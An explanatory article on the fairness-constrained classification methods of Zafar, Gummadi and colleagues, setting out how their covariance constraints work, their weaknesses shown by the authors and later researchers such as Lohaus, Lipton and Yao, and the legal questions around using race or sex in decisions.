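# Criticisms of Krishna Gummadi's fair classification methods

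## How do the fairness constraints of Zafar, Gummadi and colleagues work?

Fair classification is a field of machine learning concerned with automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. A classifier learns from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, such as "will repay" and "will not repay". If the past cases reflect discrimination, or if the classifier is less accurate for one group than another, its decisions can disadvantage people because of their race or sex. Researchers call such characteristics sensitive attributes and try to train classifiers whose decisions do not unfairly depend on them.

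Krishna Gummadi is a computer scientist and scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany, where he heads the Networked Systems group. He is also a professor at Saarland University. MPI-SWS's *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio* lists a 2017 European Research Council grant for work on fair social computing. Between 2015 and 2019, he worked with Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and Muhammad Bilal Zafar, then a doctoral student at the institute, on a way to enforce fairness while a classifier is learning, an approach known as in-processing.

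Three papers set out the method. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), an AISTATS conference paper first posted online in 2015, dealt with unequal acceptance rates. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), a World Wide Web Conference paper, extended the idea to unequal error rates. A longer article in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, also titled *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019), combined the two and corrected a mistake in the second paper.

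### Three kinds of unfairness

The 2019 article explains its terms with an invented example. Police must decide which of six pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. They can see whether a person has a bulge in their clothing and whether the person is near a crime scene. C1, C2 and C3 are three possible classifiers.

| Pedestrian | Bulge | Near crime scene | Armed | C1 | C2 | C3 |
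|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | pass |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | pass | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | pass | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | pass | stop | pass |

Disparate treatment means giving different decisions to people who differ only in the sensitive attribute. C2 stops Man 1 and lets Woman 1 pass, though both have a bulge and are near the crime scene. C3 also gives different decisions to Man 2 and Woman 2, who differ only in gender.

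Disparate impact means that one group gets the favourable decision more often than another. C1, for example, stops all three men but only two of the three women. When acceptance rates are equal across groups, there is no disparate impact, which is called demographic parity.

Disparate mistreatment is the team's term for unequal error rates between groups. C1 catches both armed men but misses one of the two armed women, so its false negative rate is 0 for men and 0.5 for women. C3 has the same error rates for men and women, because in each group it misses one of the two armed people and stops the one who is unarmed.

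Each of the three classifiers has at least one fault, but a fourth that stops only people who have a bulge and are near the crime scene could avoid them all. This is possible partly because two out of three people in each group are armed. When groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, no useful classifier can have both equal acceptance rates (demographic parity) and equal error rates, so a designer has to choose between them. Zafar and colleagues recommend demographic parity where past decisions are unreliable, as in hiring, and equal error rates where decisions can later be checked against the facts, as with a weapon search.

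### From acceptance rates to average distances

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and accepts a person if the total is zero or more. The decision boundary is where the total is exactly zero. For a person with features x, the total d(x) is called the signed distance from the boundary, though strictly it is that distance multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the weights. It is positive on the accepted side and negative on the other, and its magnitude grows with the person's distance from the boundary. Training searches for the weights θ that minimise a loss L(θ), which measures how badly the classifier fits the training data. For logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard kinds of classifier, this problem is convex, so any local best solution is also the overall best and a computer can find it reliably.

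The most obvious way to add demographic parity is to require equal acceptance rates during the search, but this makes the problem non-convex. An acceptance rate depends on how many people fall on one side of a line, so when the line moves slightly, the rate stays the same until the line crosses someone, then jumps. Most of the time, the search has no information about which way to move the line. Zafar and colleagues had the same problem with the "80% rule", a test supported by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of another's.

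They therefore used a surrogate, an easier function in place of the hard one:

minimise L(θ) subject to |(1/N) Σ (z − z̄) d(x)| ≤ c

Here N is the number of people in the training data, z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and z̄ is the average of z. The quantity between the bars is the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the signed distance. The designer picks the limit c, and a smaller c is stricter. Because d(x) is a weighted sum of features, the covariance is linear in the weights, and the problem stays convex. No other choice of weights can then have both a lower loss and a covariance closer to zero than the solution.

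The method uses the sensitive attribute only in the constraint, which applies only during training. The trained classifier can then make predictions without using anyone's race or sex as input, which avoids disparate treatment but reduces accuracy. Designers can add a separate constraint for each sensitive attribute, and an attribute with five values is converted into five yes-or-no attributes.

A little algebra shows what the constraint controls. Let p be the share of people with z = 1, so that z̄ = p, and let m₁ and m₀ be the two groups' mean signed distances. Members of group 1 enter the sum with weight 1 − p and make up a share p of the data, so together they contribute p(1 − p)m₁. Members of group 0 enter with weight −p and make up a share 1 − p, so they contribute −p(1 − p)m₀. Therefore:

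covariance = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The constraint equalises the groups' average distance from the boundary, whereas demographic parity concerns the share of each group whose distance is above zero. Zafar's doctoral thesis, *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), links the two through the intuition that groups with very different acceptance rates are also likely to have quite different average distances.

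That is often true, but it is not guaranteed in either direction. The 2019 article acknowledges that zero covariance does not imply equal acceptance rates, which is why it calls the covariance a proxy. It also says that equal acceptance rates bring the covariance close to zero in a large enough sample, which is not true in general. Suppose half the men sit at −1 and half at +1, while half the women sit at −1 and half at +5. The classifier accepts half of each group, but the averages are 0 and 2, so the covariance is not zero.

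Under this formula, the same c is also a looser limit when the groups differ more in size. It allows the averages to differ by up to 4c when the groups are equally large, but by up to about 126c when one group makes up 0.8% of the data. Zafar and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their experiments with several groups by setting each group's limit as a fraction of the unconstrained classifier's covariance for that group.

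### The authors' own counterexample

The 2019 article itself includes an example in which two groups have the same average but different acceptance rates. The dataset has one feature, running from −5 to 5, and the boundary is at zero. Ten men are split evenly across the boundary and average zero. Five women sit at −1 and one sits at +5, so the women also average zero. The covariance is therefore zero and the classifier satisfies the constraint at its strictest setting, yet it accepts 50% of the men and 17% of the women. If the accepted woman moved from +5 to +1, every decision would stay the same, but the covariance would no longer be zero.

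Zafar and colleagues reply that outliers can spoil any learning task, and that one might want to remove them before training. In this example, that would mean deleting the only woman the classifier accepts, although the constraint would at least detect the disparity afterwards. The reply is weaker as a general defence, because the mismatch can occur without an outlier. If four women are at −1 and two are at +2, their average is again zero, but the classifier accepts 33% of them and 50% of the men. Any difference in the shape of the two groups' distributions can have this effect. Later researchers examined this weakness through proofs and tests.

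Zafar, Gummadi and colleagues list two further limits, one of which concerns small groups. The method estimates the covariance from the training data, and the estimate is poor when a group has only a handful of people. In the Adult dataset, a standard dataset on the incomes of 45,222 people, the racial category "Other" made up only 0.8% of the people, and the constrained classifier did not reach parity for it. They expect small samples to hurt their method more than post-processing, which adjusts a trained classifier's outputs and uses a single score per person, while the covariance depends on all the features.

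Zafar and colleagues also admit that no formula converts c into an acceptance-rate gap, a limitation that matters more than the first to anyone who has to meet a legal standard. A smaller c went with a smaller gap in their experiments, but they said in 2017 that they had only observed this relation and that it depends on the classifier and the data. Part of the reason is that halving all the weights in d(x) also halves the covariance but changes no decisions. A designer who needs the 80% rule to hold must therefore try values of c and check the result. Zafar writes in his thesis that the method, unlike post-processing, does not always fully remove disparate impact.

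### Unequal error rates

For disparate mistreatment, the team kept the covariance but replaced d(x) with g = min(0, y·d(x)), where y is the person's true class, +1 or −1. The value of g is zero for a correct decision and negative for a wrong one, and its size grows with the person's distance from the decision boundary. The constraint therefore equalises the average of g across groups, as a proxy for how often errors occur. It has the same weakness as the constraint on d(x), because a few large errors in one group can balance many small ones in another.

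It also loses the convexity. For a linear classifier, g is concave (the papers mistakenly call it convex, which does not affect the method). The covariance adds one group's errors with a positive sign and the other's with a negative sign, so the constraint is a difference of two concave functions, known as a convex-concave constraint. Heuristic solvers for such problems tend to work well, but Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that these solvers are not guaranteed to find the best overall solution. The method covers false positives, false negatives and total errors. It does not cover rates calculated among people who received the same prediction, such as the share of flagged people who turn out to be harmless, because Zafar and colleagues found no easy way to put these into convex-concave form.

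The 2019 article corrected a mistake in the 2017 constraint on false positives. A false positive rate is a proportion of the people whose true class is negative, but the 2017 version averaged over everybody, counting people whose true class is positive as zeros. If one group has a smaller share of people whose true class is negative, the zeros dilute its errors more, and the constraint can hold even when those people are treated differently across groups. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, used in both papers, 48% of black and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend. With the old covariance at zero, the average depth of false positives among black defendants who did not reoffend would be more than a quarter greater than among their white counterparts. The corrected version computes the covariance only over people whose true class is negative, and Zafar and colleagues say that the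 earlier one would not fully remove disparate mistreatment when the groups' base rates differ.

### Fairness under an accuracy limit

US law on disparate impact has a "business necessity" clause, which lets an employer justify some disparity if the job demands it. To fit this, the team turned the problem around:

minimise |covariance| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

Here θ* is the weights of the unconstrained classifier, and γ is the extra loss the designer will tolerate. With γ = 0, the classifier becomes as fair as possible, by the covariance measure, without fitting the training data any worse.

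A finer version limits the loss for each person, so that nobody in a chosen set loses a favourable decision. Zafar and colleagues introduced it because, on a dataset of bank customers, the ordinary constraint narrowed the gap between age groups only by making the classifier reject people it would otherwise have accepted. However, a classifier can satisfy the finer version by accepting nearly everyone. In one of Zafar's tests on artificial data, it accepted 98% of one group and 100% of the other, and accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.53. Zafar and colleagues could not offer an accuracy-limited version for error rates, because standard solvers do not support the resulting problem.

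### What the original experiments found

The team first tested the method on artificial data, where they could control the link between the sensitive attribute and the correct answer. They drew 4,000 points from two overlapping clusters, one for each class, and assigned group membership so that one group fell mostly on the accepted side. An unconstrained logistic regression was 87% accurate and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. With a moderate limit on the covariance, accuracy was 82% and the acceptance rates were 44% and 62%. With a tighter limit, accuracy was 74% and the rates were 50% and 51%. When the researchers strengthened the link between group and class, getting close to equal rates reduced accuracy much more, from 87% to 60%.

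These figures show that the constraint can work in what Zafar and colleagues call a highly controlled setting. It did less well in another test in the same article, where they trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary and set c to zero. Under the stronger link, the classifier still accepted 45% of one group and 37% of the other, and its accuracy was 0.56 on data where random guessing would score 0.50.

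The main test of the error-rate constraints used COMPAS, a dataset named after a risk-scoring tool in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica compiled it from records in Broward County, Florida. The team kept about 5,300 black and white defendants and trained a logistic regression to predict who would reoffend within two years. Without constraints, its accuracy was 0.664. It wrongly flagged 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 17% of the white ones, and it missed 32% of black and 61% of white reoffenders. With constraints on both kinds of error, accuracy dropped only to 0.654, while the gap in false positives shrank from 18 percentage points to 2 and the gap in false negatives from 29 to 3. A post-processing method by Hardt, Price and Srebro reduced these gaps to 2 points and 1 point, with an accuracy of 0.632.

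This is the method's best result on real data, but the article states in a footnote that race was among the features, so the classifier used it when making decisions. The experiment therefore shows a reduction in disparate mistreatment by a classifier that involves disparate treatment, and doesn't test whether the method can avoid both at once. The figures are averages over five random splits of the data, with no measure of how much they varied.

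The 2017 paper had reported a weaker result on the same data. Accuracy fell from 0.668 to 0.661, and gaps of 3 and 11 points remained. Zafar and colleagues attributed this to the small number of training cases. The faulty constraint may also have contributed, since both gaps lie in the direction it would produce. However, the two papers split the data differently, so comparing them cannot show how much each cause mattered.

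## Does meeting the constraint make a classifier fair?

A classifier can meet the covariance constraint exactly and still accept one group far more often than another. Zafar and colleagues showed this themselves with a counterexample that relied on an outlier. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg's *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020) showed that the weakness is in the constraint itself and affects results on real data.

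### Moving the boundary

A classifier's score usually includes an intercept, a constant added to everyone's total. Raising it shifts the decision boundary without turning it, so the classifier accepts more people. The covariance stays the same because it depends on the difference between the two groups' average distances from the boundary, and both averages rise by the same amount.

Suppose four men have scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and four women have scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero. Adding a constant to all eight scores gives these results:

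| Constant added | Men accepted | Women accepted | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| +2 | 75% | 100% | 0 |

All three classifiers satisfy the constraint at its strictest setting, but one treats the groups equally, one favours men and one favours women. The constraint does not steer training towards the first, so the loss alone determines the intercept.

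Lohaus and colleagues proved this for Zafar's constraint and for a similar one by Donini and colleagues. They also adapted the team's second constraint from error rates to acceptance rates and plotted it on artificial data. This version does respond to the intercept, and it followed the real gap more closely, but still loosely.

### Flexible models

A second weakness is that a model can meet the constraint without changing any decisions, if it is flexible enough to change a few people's scores and leave the rest alone. Suppose 500 women score 0.5 lower than men on average. If the model takes ten women it already accepts and raises each of their scores by 25, the averages become equal but no decision changes.

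A linear classifier has little room to do this, because the same weights apply to everyone. A classifier with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel has much more room, because it scores people by their similarity to training cases, which lets its boundary curve around small clusters. Lohaus and colleagues trained such classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult income data, varying both the limit on the covariance and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Tightening the covariance limit reduced the acceptance gap when regularisation was strong but had no effect when it was weak.

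### The test on six datasets

Lohaus and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by comparing their own method, SearchFair, with five baselines on six datasets. The baselines were Zafar's constraint, Donini's constraint, a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues, an unconstrained classifier and a constant classifier that gives everyone the same answer. They removed the sensitive attribute from the features, set the tolerance to zero and ran every experiment ten times.

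With zero tolerance, Zafar's and Donini's constraints are algebraically the same, since both require the groups' average distances to be equal. Their results were nearly identical, so the second set adds little independent evidence. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the groups' acceptance rates on test data, first for a linear kernel and then for an RBF kernel.

| Dataset | Prediction | Unconstrained | Zafar's constraint | SearchFair |
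|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | high income | 25 / 21 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 1 |
| Dutch census | high income | 17 / 16 | 3 / 13 | 2 / 2 |
| CelebA | smiling in a photo | 25 / 20 | 21 / 17 | 2 / 1 |
| COMPAS | rearrest | 20 / 20 | 3 / 12 | 3 / 7 |
| Communities and Crime | violent crime rate | 65 / 67 | 15 / 45 | 1 / 2 |
| German Credit | creditworthiness | 5 / 5 | 7 / 6 | 4 / 5 |

On Adult with the RBF kernel, the constraint reduced the difference in average distance from 0.52 to 0.02, as designed, but the acceptance gap fell only from 21 points to 20. On the Dutch data, the constraint worked well with a linear kernel and poorly with an RBF kernel.

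The CelebA result is more damaging because the constraint failed there with the linear kernel too. The classifiers used 38 descriptions of each photo, such as "bald" or "eyeglasses", to predict whether a celebrity was smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute. SearchFair's linear classifier was fairer, with a gap of 2 points, and its error rate was only modestly higher, at 19% against 16% without any constraint. But its difference in average distance was 0.42, so a covariance limit of zero excludes it even though its acceptance rates are nearly equal.

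On COMPAS with the RBF kernel, the method failed partly because the constraint did not carry over to new people, which could also happen with a better surrogate. The groups' average distances still differed by 0.24 on test data, which Lohaus and colleagues put down to probable overfitting. The German Credit results are weak evidence either way, because the unconstrained gap was already small and the test set had only 300 people.

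The zeros for Adult are less impressive than they look, because every method that reached demographic parity there had an error rate of about 24%, the same as a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone. Most people in the data have a low income, so that classifier is fairly accurate and gives every group the same prediction, but it can't distinguish high earners from low earners.

Lohaus and colleagues also ran tests on equality of opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among people whose true class is positive. On Adult, Zafar's constraint left gaps of 9 points with the linear kernel and 15 with the RBF kernel. But Lohaus and colleagues used the linear covariance, restricted to people whose true class is positive, instead of the error-rate constraint that Zafar and colleagues designed for such cases. So these results don't show how well the error-rate constraint works.

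The researchers first chose the settings that gave each model the highest accuracy. This also put the constraint at a disadvantage, because it can favour the weakly regularised models on which the constraint has least effect. They then tried two other procedures. One discarded settings with less than 90% of the best accuracy and took the fairest of the rest. The other kept only settings with a gap below 5 points and took the most accurate. Both greatly improved the baselines, which became as fair as SearchFair on most datasets but still failed with the linear kernel on CelebA, and on Adult for equality of opportunity.

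Lohaus and colleagues object that, with such tuning, it is unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings makes the classifier fair. This is a good objection to the claim that the constraint guarantees fairness, but it matters less to someone who only needs a fair classifier and is willing to measure the acceptance rates, as Zafar and colleagues advised.

### SearchFair

SearchFair also uses a surrogate, but checks the real acceptance rates as it goes. It minimises

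L(f) + λR(f) + βΩ(f)

where L is the loss, R is a convex approximation of the gap between the groups, and Ω is the regularisation penalty. The weights λ and β determine how much R and Ω count. R keeps its sign, so a large λ does not merely shrink the gap but pushes it past zero until the classifier favours the other group.

Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the real acceptance gap changes continuously as λ changes. If the classifier favours men at one value of λ and women at another, some value in between must give equal rates. SearchFair looks for that value by binary search. It trains a classifier at the midpoint, measures the real gap, and keeps the half of the interval in which the gap changes sign. In the experiments it repeated this ten times. A crude surrogate is good enough because it is only used to guide the search.

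The guarantee applies to the whole population, but in practice the search measures the gap on a sample. On COMPAS, a gap of 7 points remained with the RBF kernel. The search also needs two starting values that favour opposite groups. The guarantee does not cover accuracy, as the constant classifiers on Adult show. Cotter's non-convex method was about as fair as SearchFair, so binary search is not the only way to get these results.

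### Closing the gap between surrogate and reality

Other researchers have tried to keep a surrogate in the constraint while limiting how far it can differ from the real acceptance rates. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, objected that Zafar and colleagues had not shown how their covariance relates to the measures people care about. They gave one example in which the average distances match but the acceptance rates differ by 25 points, and another of the reverse.

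Their solution limits the gap in one direction with a convex surrogate and in the other with a concave one, which keeps the problem convex. They then worked out how strict each limit must be to guarantee that the actual gap stays within a chosen range, and reported fairer results than earlier methods on real data.

Lohaus and colleagues found that these guarantees often cannot be used, because no classifier satisfies both limits at once. On their artificial dataset, with one of the suggested pairs of surrogates, the problem had no solution if the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in both directions. A gap between two acceptance rates cannot exceed 1, so no useful guarantee was possible. This is only one example, but it shows that a valid bound may be too loose to help. SearchFair uses the same surrogates without relying on the bounds.

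Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, measured the mismatch directly. Their "surrogate-fairness gap" is the real difference in acceptance rates minus the difference according to the surrogate:

gap = mean₁[1(d > 0) − φ(d)] − mean₀[1(d > 0) − φ(d)]

The subscripts mark the two groups, 1(d > 0) equals 1 for an accepted person and 0 for a rejected one, and φ is the surrogate. For Zafar's covariance, φ(d) is d. An accepted person at distance 1 adds nothing to the mismatch, while one at distance 10 adds −9, although both are accepted. If people at large distances are more common in one group, the surrogate can differ greatly from the real acceptance rates.

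Yao and colleagues found that cases unusually far from the boundary made up 7.6% of the Adult data, 5.1% of COMPAS and 0.8% of a bank marketing dataset. Nearly all were on the accepted side. They argue that these cases also make the results less stable, because a few of them can substantially change a group's average.

They therefore replaced d with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

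φ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wd))

A larger w makes the curve steeper. With w = 5, a person at distance 1 counts as 0.993 and a person at distance 10 counts as almost exactly 1, so distant cases no longer dominate. In tests with linear classifiers on the same three datasets, this surrogate generally gave smaller acceptance gaps than the covariance and other unbounded surrogates, with comparable accuracy and less variation. Making the two groups more equal in size also helped, though it sometimes reduced accuracy.

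A bounded surrogate can guarantee a limit on the difference in acceptance rates between groups. If everyone's φ is within γ of their decision (0 or 1), replacing φ with the decision changes each group's average by at most γ. A surrogate difference of ε then allows a difference in acceptance rates of at most ε + 2γ. The covariance has no such bound because d has no upper limit. However, a bounded surrogate loses convexity, and a very steep curve is almost as hard to optimise as the acceptance rates themselves.

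Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, accepted that drawback. Yao and colleagues had added their surrogate to the loss as a penalty, which does not ensure that the final classifier meets a particular limit. Khatti and colleagues instead imposed a hard constraint on the surrogate, which was either a sigmoid or a smoothed step function. They stated the limit as a ratio of acceptance rates, as in the 80% rule.

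They tested this on Adult with a small neural network and on law school data with a linear model. With an ordinary sigmoid, the classifiers fell well short of the requested ratio. When the researchers made both curves 50 times steeper, the requested and actual ratios matched closely. For comparison, they also used Zafar's covariance. They could reach a given ratio with it, but had no simple way to tell which covariance limit would produce that ratio. Zafar and colleagues had admitted this limitation, and the newer method largely removes it. The main results are for training data, though Khatti and colleagues report similar ones for test data.

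Under the 80% rule, their network was 81.4% accurate on Adult, compared with roughly 76% for a constant classifier, so fairness on this dataset doesn't always require giving everyone the same answer. A more flexible model, more features and a looser target may all have helped. When they added a second fairness constraint at the same level, accuracy fell to 75.7%, about the same as a constant classifier's.

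Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, also avoided a surrogate. They gave each person a yes-or-no variable for whether their score exceeds a threshold, so the fairness constraint is based on exact counts of people. The resulting problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Simply letting the variables take values between 0 and 1 doesn't work, because setting them all to one half satisfies the fairness constraint whatever the scores are. Deza and colleagues developed a tighter approximation and faster algorithms, and report competitive results with much shorter training times than the leading alternatives. Zafar's constraint is still far easier to solve.

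### Broader comparisons

Zafar's method looks better in a wider comparison than in Lohaus's tests. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) tested 18 variants of 13 approaches on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Three of the variants were Zafar's: demographic parity with a fairness limit, demographic parity with an accuracy limit, and equal error rates. Every approach improved the fairness measure it targeted, though none was perfectly fair on all five measures. On Adult, methods that targeted demographic parity generally lost more accuracy than those that targeted error rates. Zafar's accuracy-limited version was an exception, because it is designed to limit that loss.

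These findings are compatible with Lohaus's. Islam and colleagues used logistic regression, which has a linear boundary, and asked whether each method improved fairness. Lohaus and colleagues also tried curved boundaries and asked whether the gap reached zero. The two studies broadly agree where they overlap most. With a linear kernel, Zafar's constraint cut the gap Lohaus measured on COMPAS from 20 points to 3. Islam's comparison did not include CelebA or Communities and Crime, where the linear version left the largest gaps. The studies' demographic parity scores are also not directly comparable, because Islam measured the ratio of acceptance rates and Lohaus measured the difference.

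Researchers disagree more about stability. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) built an open benchmark and found that fair algorithms tend to be sensitive to how the data is split into training and test sets. They concluded that such methods might be "more brittle than previously thought". Yao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the covariance proxy is unstable. But Islam and colleagues found that most approaches varied little between training sets, with a few outliers.

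The two comparisons covered different sets of algorithms, and "sensitive" and "low variance" are not opposites on a single scale. Lohaus's figures include the variation over ten runs. For demographic parity, the gap under Zafar's constraint had a standard deviation of at most 3 points on the four larger datasets, and 4 to 6 points on Communities and Crime and German Credit, which had 1,500 and 700 training cases. The unconstrained classifiers also varied more on the two small datasets, by 3 to 5 points. Small samples therefore seem to explain much of the instability in that test, and the constraint only a little.

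Errors in the training data can be a bigger threat. Islam and colleagues corrupted the COMPAS records of half the African-American defendants and a tenth of the others. In three separate versions, they swapped ages with numbers of prior convictions, distorted those two values, and deleted values for race and reoffending before filling them in with standard software. They concluded that methods applied before or during training often miss their fairness targets when the data is faulty.

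Methods that aimed at demographic parity typically stayed within 5% of their usual fairness scores, while those that aimed at equal error rates lost 8% to 20%. This is probably because equalising error rates depends on reliable labels and predictions, whereas acceptance rates can be equalised without knowing which decisions are correct. Zafar's parity method lost only another 2% to 4% in accuracy, but it had already lost a good deal to meet its constraint. The risk is greater for the team's error-rate method, although Islam and colleagues' three named examples of large losses are all methods by other researchers.

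## What must the method know about race or sex, and when?

The covariance constraint needs each person's race or sex during training but not afterwards. Zafar and colleagues present this as an advantage over post-processing, which usually sets a different threshold for each group and so needs the sensitive attribute of everyone being classified. Critics reply that leaving the attribute out of decisions reduces accuracy and can achieve little, because other features may stand in for race or sex. Many organisations also lack the data on race needed for training, or are not allowed to collect it.

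### What it costs to leave the attribute out

For error rates, Zafar and colleagues tested the method with and without the attribute on one real dataset, New York police records of pedestrians whom officers stopped in 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The officers found no weapon in 97% of cases, so the team reduced the data to 5,832 people, half of them armed. A logistic regression without fairness constraints was 75.1% accurate at predicting who was armed. Its false positive rates for black and white pedestrians differed by 27 percentage points, and its false negative rates by 12. The table shows the results when the team tried to equalise both error rates.

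| Method | Uses race to decide | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | no | 64.2% | 5 points | 4 points |
| Covariance constraint | yes | 72.6% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Post-processing (Hardt and colleagues) | yes | 72.2% | 2 points | 6 points |

Making the classifier fair lowered its accuracy by about 11 points when it could not use race and by 2.5 points when it could. This dataset may exaggerate the difference, because balancing it made race a strong predictor of whether a pedestrian had a weapon. In the balanced sample, 83% of white pedestrians had one, against 43% of black pedestrians, so guessing from race alone would be right for 61% of people. The sample also had only 160 unarmed white pedestrians, which left about 48 in each test set to estimate one of the error rates.

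On the Adult income data, the team gave the constrained classifier access to each person's sex. It was 83.9% accurate and left a 9-point gap in acceptance rates between men and women. Post-processing cut the gap to 1 point with 82.8% accuracy. When the team loosened the post-processing thresholds to allow a similar gap, accuracy rose to 84.0% with a gap of 7 points. On the bank marketing data, the two methods' accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other. These results suggest that, with the same information, the constraint performs about as well as post-processing but not better than it.

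### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argued in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that hiding race or sex from the finished classifier reduces accuracy and can also reorder people within each group for reasons unrelated to merit.

They invented a company that had always hired on work experience alone. Female applicants have 5 years of experience on average and male applicants have 11, and the company hired about half of the applicants with 10 years. The only other feature is hair length, measured on a scale from 0 to 35. It averages 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men.

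If experience were the only feature, a classifier could equalise the groups' average scores only by giving experience no weight. Hair length provides another way. With weight a on experience and b on hair, the strictest covariance limit requires

a(5 − 11) + b(17.5 − 7.8) = 0

so b is about 0.62a, and each unit of hair counts as much as 0.62 years of experience. A man with 8 years of experience and hair of length 15 then scores 17.3a. A woman with 12 years and hair of length 4 scores 14.5a, so he ranks above her under a rule meant to help women.

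Lipton and colleagues ran Zafar's published code on 2,000 simulated applicants. Hiring rates for men and women were almost equal, but the classifier rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough. Few employers would use hair length in a hiring model, as the researchers concede, but the same mechanism operates with any feature that partly reveals sex, such as field of study.

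They also proved that group thresholds are at least as accurate as any such classifier with the same acceptance rates. If a person has probability p of belonging to the positive class, accepting rather than rejecting them raises the expected number of correct decisions by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This gain grows with p, so the most accurate way to accept a given share of a group is to accept the people with the highest p, which amounts to setting a threshold for that group. The proof assumes that the designer knows these probabilities exactly, which no one does in practice, and it measures accuracy against labels that may reflect discrimination.

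At the other extreme, the remaining features may reveal sex completely. A flexible enough model can then infer each person's sex and apply separate thresholds to men and women, even though sex is not one of its inputs. The constraint also gives developers a reason to add features that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) repeats the objection, using Zafar's method as its example, and adds that such methods ignore what caused the disparity.

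### How large is the effect on real data?

Lipton and colleagues looked for the same effect in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "reject". The other features were weak predictors of sex. A model that used them to predict it had an AUC of 0.59, which means it would rank a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59% of the time.

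On the half of the data kept for testing, the constraint changed 43 decisions from "admit" to "reject", and 5 of those 43 applicants were women whose other features resembled men's. This harmed people the constraint should protect, but the harm was small among about 4,500 applicants. The constraint raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6% and could not raise it further. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, a negligible improvement. Their greater advantage was that they could reach about 100% while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

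The researchers then compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The sensitive attribute was sex in Income and Credit and marital status in the other three. The figures below are one group's acceptance rate as a percentage of the other's, so 100% is parity. The thresholds are set so that accuracy matches that of the constrained classifier.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Covariance constraint | Group thresholds |
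|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On the Income and Credit datasets, the constraint made the ratio slightly worse, and on Credit accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues explain the Credit result by the approximate optimisation and say they did not set out to beat this method. Income is a version of the Adult data, on which Lohaus and colleagues brought the gap to zero with the same constraint, though the resulting classifier was only as accurate as a constant one. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much the constraint can reduce disparity, but better evidence of how much accuracy designers can preserve by using the attribute openly.

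### Reasons to keep it out of decisions

Group thresholds hold people to openly different standards because of their race or sex, which US law often forbids. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from discriminating on those grounds, and since 1991 it has specifically banned using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Zafar and colleagues note that post-processing can't be used where such rules apply, or where the decision-maker can't see the attribute for privacy reasons. Where group thresholds are illegal, a small loss of accuracy from using another method matters little.

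Lipton and colleagues partly agree. They observe that training of this kind fits the ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. The Court ruled against the city but left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test, which resembles applying a constraint during training.

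The legal protection is less secure than this suggests, though. In law, disparate treatment also covers the deliberate use of a stand-in, such as refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods to avoid lending to black applicants. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and restrict their own definition to explicit use of the attribute. A hiring model that rewards long hair is hard to classify, because nobody chose hair length to harm anyone, but the designer did add the constraint to change outcomes by sex. Lipton and colleagues argue that if the features reveal the attribute completely, such a model deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses the attribute directly. They also consider it debatable whether the law forbids every open use of the attribute to help a disadvantaged group.

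### Is post-processing really better?

Where the law does permit group thresholds, the remaining argument for constrained training is that it might produce better classifiers. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested that claim for equal error rates in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hardt co-invented the post-processing method they defend.

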